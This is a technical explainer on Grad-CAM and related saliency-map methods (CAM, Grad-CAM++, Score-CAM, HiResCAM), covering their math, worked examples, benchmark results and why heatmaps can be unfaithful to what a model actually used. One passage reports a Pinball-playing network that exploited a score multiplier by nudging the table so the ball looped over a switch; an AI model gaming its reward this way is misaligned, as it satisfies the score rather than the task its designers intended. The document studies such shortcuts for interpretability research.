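# Grad-CAM Saliency Maps and Their Limits as Explanations of Multi-Step Model Reasoning

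## What a heatmap is asked to explain

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for showing which parts of an image contributed to a neural network's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, then the standard tool for recognising images. It produces a saliency map, or heatmap, which scores each region of the input by its importance to one output and is usually laid over the photograph in colour. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "train", and the heatmap for that label is brightest on the tracks. This suggests a mistake in either the classifier or the heatmap. The classifier may have relied on the tracks instead of the train, as the heatmap indicates, or it may have relied on the carriages, in which case the heatmap is wrong.

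Real networks produce maps like this. Photographs of trains nearly always contain tracks, so a network that learns only from one label per image has little evidence of whether "train" refers to the train or the tracks. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, used CAM (class activation mapping), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to locate objects and found that the maps for "train" spread over the tracks. To remove this error, they sorted the network's internal features for each class into a few clusters, had a person mark the clusters that stood for background, and deleted every map location that matched one. Of 1,000 object classes, 182 had such a cluster. Localization of those classes improved by an average of 4.9%, and the score for snowmobiles, which tend to appear with snow, rose from 32% to 60%. They also used cleaned maps to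 train a system that labels every pixel, and its overlap with the true outlines of trains rose by 10.0 points on one set of images and 18.9 on another.

The cleaning did not change the snowmobile classifier. If the classifier relied on snow before, it still did afterwards, but the better-looking map no longer showed that reliance.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A convolutional network passes it through a series of layers, each with a set of filters, which are grids of weights a few cells wide. A filter slides across its input, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The network then applies a simple function to the results, typically one that sets negative values to zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map, and its values are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low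 elsewhere. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, also called channels, and each filter in the next layer slides over all of them together.

Training sets the weights, and the patterns that filters learn to detect follow a rough order from simple to complex. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that filters in the first layer respond to edges at various angles and to opposing colours, and that the next layer combines these into corners and curves. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes a progression in higher layers from simple textures to more complex objects. Pooling layers also shrink the maps by merging neighbouring cells. In VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for many of their experiments, the last convolutional layer produces maps of only 14 by 14 cells. A heatmap made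 from that layer is therefore coarse, and software has to stretch it to the size of the photograph.

The final stage of the network turns the last feature maps into one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of "train" can rise merely because the score for "bus" fell. Heatmap methods usually start from the raw score for that reason. The computation from pixels to scores is one forward pass.

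A gradient measures how much the score would change if a number earlier in the network changed slightly. If raising one cell of a feature map by 0.01 raises the "train" score by 0.03, the gradient at that cell is about 3. A negative gradient means that raising the cell would lower the score. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every cell, so the cells don't have to be changed one by one. It starts at the chosen score and works back through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights.

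Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heatmaps directly out of such gradients. Their starting point was a classifier simple enough to need no explaining, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network does not have this form overall, but close to a particular image a function of this form approximates it, with w now the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels. The map therefore highlights the pixels where a small change moves the score most. Because the gradient describes only small changes, the map may not predict what happens when someone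 paints out the tracks altogether.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a layer of feature maps, before it reaches the input, and combines the gradients there with the maps. It can also start from outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to visual question answering and image captioning, which extends its use to models that generate text.

### Tokens, attention and written steps

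The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* still calls convolutional networks a cornerstone of computer vision, "alongside vision transformers". A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, in images. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer updates each list by mixing in information from other tokens. Each layer controls this mixing with attention weights, which it computes afresh for each input and which add up to one for any one token. A single layer can therefore add information from a carriage at the far edge of the picture to the list for a patch of rail, whereas a convolutional filter covers only its own neighbourhood.

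A vision-language model takes image patches and words as input and writes text one token at a time. Each forward pass scores every token in the vocabulary; the model selects one, adds it to the sequence and runs again. The text it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. For example, if asked how many carriages a train has, it might write that two carriages are before the bridge and three are after it, and then answer "five". Those sentences become input to later passes, so they can influence the answer, but only an experiment can show whether they did in a given case.

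### Three kinds of step

"Multi-step reasoning" can mean the work of successive layers within one forward pass. A middle layer may detect wheels, windows and rails, and a later layer may combine them into evidence for "train". The intermediate results exist only as activations, the numbers each layer computes, and are never written out as text.

In current writing about language models, multi-step reasoning more often means a chain of thought, where the steps are sentences. The model generates each sentence one token at a time, and each token takes a forward pass through all the layers.

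The steps can also be the actions of an agent, a system whose outputs change the situation it faces next. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a network that had learned to play the Atari game Pinball. They drew heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output score backwards among the pixels. The maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the levers a human player uses to hit the ball. Following this clue, the researchers inspected the recorded games to see the order of the moves, which the heatmaps did not show. The network steered the ball into a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely.

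An agent built on a vision-language model combines every kind of step. Each forward pass runs through the model's layers, successive passes generate text, and the text ends in an action that changes the next image.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of two standards for explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can meet either standard without the other. If a classifier recognizes a train by the tracks, a heatmap highlighting the tracks is faithful but implausible as an account of why the picture shows a train, while one highlighting the carriages is plausible but unfaithful.

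In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) use this example to criticize the common practice of grading heatmaps by their overlap with the object. The practice assumes that the model used the object, but heatmaps are made partly to check whether it did.

In one well-documented case, a heatmap that looked absurd correctly showed what the model was using. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount that a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition recognised trains by rails, boats by water and horses by a copyright mark. For horses, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the map by editing pictures. When they cut the mark out, the evidence for "horse"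 weakened markedly, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that summarises statistics of small image patches without a deep stack of layers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) found that a deep network on the same task relied on the object and ignored the context. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found, however, that a deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. They had missed this when inspecting the heatmaps themselves, and found it when they sorted the maps into groups by computer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows the same weakness in a classifier of smiling faces. When the strength of a watermark varied with the label, the watermark sometimes outweighed the shape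 of the mouth. Reliance on rails can be checked with a picture of empty track, which a classifier that relies on them will get wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests collecting such pictures for training as a remedy.

People cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they would not need the explanation, so their approval measures plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to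 do with how the system reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts this usefulness as a separate quality, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

A heatmap cannot be expected to be completely faithful to the model it explains. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a fully faithful explanation would have to describe the entire model, and no one could understand such a description. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

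Written explanations have the same problem. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that, in tasks that combine images and text, an explanation can be correct about the world but still unfaithful because the model reached the same conclusion another way. Fluent text may make this harder to notice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train large language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

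### Where the evidence lay, and how the model used it

A heatmap can be judged on whether it shows where in the input the evidence for an output lay, and on whether it shows how the model reached that output, including what it derived from the evidence, in what order, and which intermediate results affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the ideal explanation as one that extracts "the whole causal chain from input to output". They add that no such explanation was available and that pixel scores are a reduced form of it.

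A map can look reasonable on the first count and still not help with the second. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows on images with a red patch added as a misleading cue. The network then labelled a picture of a sheep "cow". Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, where a person would look too. But the error came from the network's dependence on the patch, and this picture had no patch to highlight. The paper identifies the cause with a different method, which traces a prediction back to the pixels of the training images.

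## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM generalises CAM, an earlier method that works only on networks with a specific arrangement of final layers. On those networks, both methods produce the same map, and its exact relation to the class score can be derived in a few lines of arithmetic. Grad-CAM uses the same procedure on other networks, but the relation no longer holds exactly.

### CAM and the network it needs

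Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, located objects with classifiers that had learned only from image labels. Their method depends on the head, the part of a network that turns the last feature maps into class scores. In VGG-16 the head is a stack of fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, so the contribution of one location is hard to separate from the rest. CAM requires a simpler head. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with the mean of its cells, and a single linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight for the class and adds up the products:

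Fₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

y = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ + b

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z is the number of cells in a map, and Fₖ is the map's mean. The class score is y, wₖ is the weight that connects map k to the class, and b is the constant bias. Zhou and colleagues summed the cells instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale, and set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

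CAM applies the same weights to the maps before the averaging, while the locations are still there:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

A cell of the heatmap M has a high value where patterns that count toward the class are strong. Each class has its own weights, so each has its own map. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

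Most networks of the time did not have this head, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt them. They replaced the fully connected layers with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer and the simple head, then trained the result further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The rebuilt VGG network's top prediction was wrong on 33.4% of test images, up from 31.2%. The error rate of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The loss of accuracy was often tolerable for locating objects, but a further drawback for explanation is that the map describes the rebuilt network, and the original may work differently.

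### From gradients to a map

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the rebuilding by taking the weights from gradients, which any network of this kind can supply.

The user first chooses a target, usually a raw class score, though any output that has a gradient will work. Grad-CAM can map the support for any candidate answer, not only the model's highest-scoring one. For example, when a model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph, the map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

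The user also chooses a layer, normally the last convolutional one. A forward pass records that layer's feature maps. A backward pass then starts from the target and stops at the same layer, which gives one gradient for every cell of every map. In VGG-16 that makes 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells, or about 100,000 gradients. Grad-CAM averages them within each map to get one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

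The symbol ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) stands for the gradient of the score with respect to one cell. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Finally, software enlarges L to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells, and rescales the values to the range 0 to 1 for display. The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

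The sum over k merges all the channels, so the heatmap does not show which pattern made a cell bright. The weights αₖ retain some of this information. In a later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues combined these weights with a technique that names channels after the concepts they respond to. For a bookshop scene, the channels with the highest weights responded to books and shelves, and those with the lowest responded to sky, road, water and cars.

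Rescaling removes information about the strength of the evidence for a class, because every map with any positive value ends up with a maximum of 1, whether the class score was high or low. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" was then 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM withstands such manipulation. The result also shows that a class can have a crisp map even when the model assigns it a very low probability.

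### A worked example

Suppose a network with the CAM head has only two feature maps in its last layer, each with four cells. One responds to wheels and the other to wings. For the class "train", the wheel map has a weight of 2, the wing map has a weight of −1, and there is no bias. In one picture, the wheel map has a 4 in its top left cell and the wing map has a 2 in its bottom right cell.

The mean of the wheel map is 1 and that of the wing map is 0.5, so the score for "train" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Raising any one cell of the wheel map by 1 raises the map's mean by 0.25 and the score by 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 in every cell of that map. By the same reasoning, it is −0.25 in every cell of the wing map. Because the gradient is the same in every cell of a map, averaging it gives channel weights of 0.5 for the wheel map and −0.25 for the wing map.

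| Cell | Wheel map | Wing map | CAM | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | Grad-CAM after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |

Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by four, the number of cells. Its values sum to 1.5, the same as the score. The ReLU then removes the −0.5 contributed by the wings, which raises the sum to 2. The finished heatmap highlights the wheels but doesn't show that the wings counted against "train".

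### Why the maps agree, and what they add up to

The same result holds for any number of channels and cells. Putting the formula for the mean into the formula for the score gives

y = Σₖ (wₖ/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) + b

Each cell of map k enters this sum once, multiplied by wₖ/Z, so the gradient of the score with respect to that cell is wₖ/Z. It does not depend on the location or on the image. The average of Z copies of wₖ/Z is again wₖ/Z, hence αₖ = wₖ/Z, and

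Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) = M(i, j)/Z

Rescaling the map for display removes the factor 1/Z, so Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same picture on such a network, apart from the effect of the ReLU.

Adding up the cells of the unrectified map gives the relation to the score:

Σᵢⱼ Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ = y − b

The values in the map's cells add up to the score minus the bias. Setting all the activations in one cell to zero, while leaving the others unchanged, would lower the score by exactly that cell's value. In the example, clearing the top left cell lowers the score by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5.

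Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked the equality on DenseNet-121, a network with this head that they had trained to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays. On eight images, CAM and a suitably scaled Grad-CAM differed by at most 0.0000153, where the highest value in the maps was 31.25. Since the weights are known in advance, all 14 maps came from one forward pass with no backward pass. They conclude that a map used as a safeguard is not an independent measurement of the decision, because it comes from the same features and weights as the score. The map adds information about where the evidence lies, but a confident mistake will also have plenty of evidence on its map.

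The identity applies only to the head. It takes the last feature maps as given, although the earlier layers do most of the processing that turns pixels into evidence for wheels or wings. It also applies to cells of a feature map rather than patches of the photograph, and after many convolutions the value in one cell can depend on a wide area of the image.

In VGG-16, the fully connected layers treat different locations differently, and the ReLUs between them switch on or off depending on the image. The gradient therefore varies from cell to cell, and its average doesn't represent every cell. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight in such networks as a "partial linearization" of the layers above, meaning a straight-line approximation of their behaviour around the given image. The resulting map may not sum to the score, and the averaging can also highlight the wrong places, which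 is why Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM.

### The choice of layer and the coarse grid

Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because its channels respond to the most complex patterns and the fully connected layers after it discard location. When they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse. In a network with 200 layers, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but changed more where the network reduced its grid size.

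Using a late layer lowers the heatmap's resolution. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of VGG-16's grid corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. DenseNet-121, as Chapagai and colleagues used it, reduces an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10. The smooth outlines in a published heatmap come from interpolating the grid, which adds no detail about the model.

Zhou and colleagues had already found that a finer grid helped to locate objects. Another network, GoogLeNet, ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and they removed some of its layers to get 14 by 14. This raised its classification error from 31.9% to 35.0% but lowered its localisation error from 60.1% to 56.4%.

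Vision transformers have no convolutional layer at this point, so the user has to choose a substitute. Chapagai and colleagues used the 400 image patches entering the attention layer of their transformer's last block. Each patch was represented by 768 numbers, and they treated these as 768 feature maps on a 20 by 20 grid. The formula still works on this input, but the proof above does not apply because this transformer has no pooling head.

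### Evidence against a class, and finer detail

Selvaraju and colleagues recovered the evidence that the ReLU deletes by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging and leaving everything else unchanged. They call the results counterfactual explanations because the maps highlight regions whose removal should make the model more confident in the class. In the worked example, the reversed weights are −0.5 for wheels and 0.25 for wings, and the ReLU leaves only a 0.5 in the bottom right cell. Removing the wings would raise the score from 1.5 to 2. With a more complicated head, complete removal might have a different effect.

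A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but its grid is too coarse to show whether the stripes mattered. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues created Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the map with guided backpropagation. This older technique carries the backward pass down to the pixels and discards negative gradients at every ReLU. It gives a sharp picture of edges and textures, but the pictures for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it pixel by pixel with this picture, which keeps the sharp detail only where the map is bright. For "tiger cat", the result showed stripes, pointed ears and eyes.

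The fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM image is less reliable than its sharpness suggests. Draelos and Carin cite later work which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Stripes may therefore appear because the photograph contains stripes in a region that Grad-CAM marked, whether or not the classifier relied on them.

### The original results

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their maps mainly by measuring how well the maps located objects. They kept the cells above 15% of each map's maximum, took the largest connected area and drew a box around it. On the ImageNet benchmark, a top-1 answer is correct only if the highest-scoring class is right and the box matches the object closely enough.

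On this measure, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had an error of 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt VGG and 61.12% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. When each method could use its five best classes, CAM had a lower error than Grad-CAM, 45.14% against 46.41%. Grad-CAM's small advantage on the single best class seems to come from the better classifier. VGG-16 named the right class for 69.6% of images and the rebuilt network for 66.6%. Among those images, the boxes were right about 62% of the time with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM's practical appeal was that it matched CAM's localisation without the retraining.

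Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps for training, substituting them for CAM maps in a segmentation method by Kolesnikov and colleagues that learns to outline objects from image labels. The average overlap with the true outlines rose from 44.6 to 49.6 on a scale of 100. The maps caused some failures. The outlines of two people covered only their faces, perhaps because faces were the most useful evidence for "person", and the thin frames of bicycles disappeared in the 14 by 14 grid.

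Selvaraju and colleagues changed parts of the formula one at a time to see which mattered. For these tests they processed one crop of each image, instead of the ten used for the main results, so the standard method's error is somewhat higher.

| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
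| Maximum of the gradients instead of their average | 59.96% |
| Backward pass with the guided backpropagation rule | 59.14% |
| Backward pass with the deconvolution rule | 83.95% |

The final ReLU made a large difference. Negative values tend to lie on objects of other classes, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes spread beyond the target object. Averaging the gradients worked barely better than taking their maximum.

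Selvaraju and colleagues did not adopt either of the two versions that beat the standard one on the ImageNet benchmark. Maps from absolute gradients looked a little worse to them, and maps from the guided rule separated classes less well. They point out that most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class, so the benchmark barely penalises a map that mixes classes up. Their reasoning is sensible, but both the benchmark and inspection by eye favour maps that highlight the object, regardless of what the classifier relied on. To test faithfulness separately, they compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the score.

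### Variants with other weights

Most later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods and gives their common form as a sum of maps Aₖ with weights αₖ, usually followed by a ReLU. The methods differ mostly in how they calculate αₖ.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, were concerned with pictures that contain several objects of the same class. They imagine three feature maps of 80 cells, each responding to a different view of the object, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. The gradient is 1 in active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's averages are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller responses almost vanish from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ gives every cell its own coefficient and ignores negative gradients:

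αₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i, j) · ReLU( ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) )

In the imagined case, suitable coefficients c make all three maps equally strong. The argument depends on a head where inactive cells have a gradient of zero. With the CAM head, every cell of a map has the same gradient, so the size of the active area does not affect the weight.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use second and third derivatives of the score to calculate the coefficients in the general case. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) criticises this derivation and finds that ordinary Grad-CAM produces almost the same heatmaps if the negative gradients are set to zero before the averaging. Setting them to zero can change the heatmap. Suppose the wings in the worked example were in the same cell as the wheels. Grad-CAM would subtract their 0.5 and show 1.5 there. With positive gradients only, the wings would have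 no weight and the cell would show 2.

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness of gradients called saturation. For example, a score might rise with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stay at 1. If the activation is 2, a small change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the activation would drop the score to zero. The method fades the image in from black and calculates gradients along the way, normally in 50 steps. In the example, the gradient is 1 early in the fade, so the activation gets some credit. The paper describes the result as equivalent to averaging the Grad-CAM maps of the partly faded images.

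The measured improvements were mostly small. On ResNet-50, the share of the heatmap that fell inside the objects' bounding boxes rose from 60.08% to 60.41%. Computing a map with 20 steps took 54.8 milliseconds, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the region where the channel responded stays visible. It then runs the network on this masked image and compares the class score with that of a baseline image. A softmax over all the channels turns the differences into weights. Since a softmax never gives a negative number, no channel can count against the class, unlike in Grad-CAM.

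Part of their case against gradients is an image in which the channel with the largest Grad-CAM weight responded to an animal's head. Keeping only that channel's region visible raised the score less than doing the same for two other channels. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map is its weight multiplied by its activations, so a large weight alone does not mean a large contribution.

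In the main test, Wang and colleagues kept the half of each image that the heatmap marked as most important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 45.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. This test favors Score-CAM because its weights also come from the model's response to masked images.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test with VGG-16 on another set of photographs, keeping only the top 15% of the pixels. The drop was 49.5% for Grad-CAM and 60.6% for Grad-CAM++, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' order. The ranking of these methods may change with the images or the share of pixels kept.

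*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) also avoids gradients, but it intervenes inside the network by removing one feature map at a time. It bases each map's weight on the resulting change in the class score. In the worked example, removing the wheel map lowers the score by 2 and removing the wing map raises it by 0.5. The method also gives weight to the saturated activation, because removing it lowers the score. However, if two channels are redundant and either alone can keep the score at its ceiling, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any weight.

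Both gradient-free methods are slow in their basic form because they need a forward pass for each channel, which means 512 passes for the last layer of VGG-16. Later versions group the channels or select only a few. Eshghi and colleagues mention that the gradient-free method ReciproCAM reportedly runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

Other papers combine the approaches. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradient maps tend to be noisy and miss parts of the object, while maps from masked images cover more of it but blur its boundaries. The method removes the weakest values from a Grad-CAM map and blends the result with a Score-CAM map. Where the blend and the Score-CAM map agree, the final heatmap takes the higher value, and where they differ, it moves towards the average. The final heatmap can show the object more completely, but a pixel's brightness no longer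 represents a single quantity in the network.

A decade after its introduction, Grad-CAM is still a standard starting point. Eshghi and colleagues call methods of its type "the fastest and most convenient first-line diagnostic tools", and list coarse maps and saturation as its main weaknesses. They find that newer methods do not reliably improve on older ones, and that no choice of weights combines faithfulness, fine resolution, low compute and use on any model. Some methods also serve a different purpose. Finer-CAM, for example, starts from the difference between the scores of two similar classes, so its map shows why the model scored one bird species above another and leaves out features that both share. They ask researchers to report the model, layer, target and rescaling behind each heatmap, along with the number of passes and any other models used, because papers often differ in these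 choices, which makes their results hard to compare.

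## When the heatmap and the computation come apart

Grad-CAM multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same averaged gradient, but a later fully connected layer has a separate weight for each location. The same pattern can therefore raise a class's score in one corner of the image and have no effect in another. Averaging removes that difference, so the heatmap may highlight places that had no effect on the score.

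### One weight for every location

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map, which responds to wheels. A picture has wheels in the top left and the bottom right. Written row by row, the map is

A = [[3, 0], [0, 3]]

It feeds a linear layer that has one weight for each cell:

w = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

The score for "train" is 3 × 2 = 6, and all of it comes from the top left. The layer multiplies the activation for the wheels in the bottom right by zero, so removing them wouldn't change the score.

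Because the layer is linear, the gradient in each cell is that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by that number. Both corners receive 1.5, so they are equally bright in the heatmap.

Averaging can also make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. If the weight in the bottom right were −1, the wheels there would lower the score from 6 to 3. The average gradient would still be positive, at 0.25, and Grad-CAM would give both corners 0.75. More generally, as Draelos and Carin describe, Grad-CAM can only copy the feature map's pattern within a channel or reverse the sign of all of it. It loses any rescaling or change of sign that later layers apply to single cells.

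### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

The ReLU, the enlargement and the rescaling follow as before, and the method needs the same two passes as Grad-CAM. In the example it separates the two corners:

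| Cell | Activation | Weight | Contribution to the score | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | 6 | 6 | 3 |

HiResCAM matches the contributions in this way on every network whose last feature maps go straight into one fully connected layer. The score of such a network is

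y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b

The gradient at a cell is its weight wₖ(i, j), so H(i, j) is the part of the sum from location (i, j). On all these networks, HiResCAM's values before the ReLU therefore add up to y − b, as Grad-CAM's do only with a pooling head.

The proof depends on the gradient staying the same whatever the activations are. In a head with several fully connected layers, the gradient changes when a ReLU between the layers switches on or off. Suppose a head computes y = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 3) from two cells, each with an activation of 2. The score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell a value of 2. Removing either cell lowers the score by only 1, and the two values add up to four times the score. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the correct drop if the score falls at a constant rate until the activation reaches zero, but here the score stops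 falling once the activation reaches 1.

Draelos and Carin say that neither method has a guarantee on such networks, which include VGG-16, and that they know of no gradient-based method with one for every architecture and layer. Where an explanation has to be trustworthy, they recommend choosing the network to suit the method, with a pooling head for CAM or a single fully connected layer for HiResCAM.

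Users do not always meet these conditions. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which explains models that detect animals in aerial photographs, applies HiResCAM inside the detector Faster R-CNN because the method keeps more spatial detail. The proof does not cover this use, because Faster R-CNN has several more layers between the chosen feature maps and the class score. The map may still be a reasonable approximation, but confirming that would require a separate test.

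### Bigger maps, closer to the object

To compare the methods on trained networks, Draelos and Carin altered ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one fully connected layer with no pooling before it. They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. In these networks, each location's true contribution can be calculated from the weights and compared with the heatmap. HiResCAM's distance from the true contributions was zero for every class, as the proof guaranteed. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet.

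Those distances show that the maps differ but give little detail about how, so Draelos and Carin asked crowd workers to compare them. They randomly chose 250 image-class pairs and showed the two heatmaps for each pair side by side, without saying which was which. Five workers per pair judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. In all, 42 workers gave 3,750 answers.

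Grad-CAM's highlights were more often rated smoother than HiResCAM's in all 20 classes, more focused on the object in 18 and bigger in 16. For trains, the Grad-CAM map was rated more focused on the train in 62% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 16%. Someone who judged quality by focus on the object would therefore usually have picked Grad-CAM's map, which is less faithful. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the objects' outlines slightly more (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet), though overlap is a poor way to judge an explanation.

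Draelos and Carin suggest that the difference arises because classifiers tend to rely on small, distinctive parts of an object, and Grad-CAM spreads the highlight beyond them. In one photograph they analyzed channel by channel, averaging gave more prominence to some channels that happened to cover more of the object. This is a single example, and Grad-CAM does not always spread the highlight. For potted plants, respondents judged the HiResCAM map to be bigger in 68% of answers. In one such picture, the network appeared from the Grad-CAM map to have used only the plant, but the HiResCAM map showed that it had also used other parts of the scene.

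The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans. For two lung abnormalities, the HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the model because it seemed to rely on the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin did not count how often this happens.

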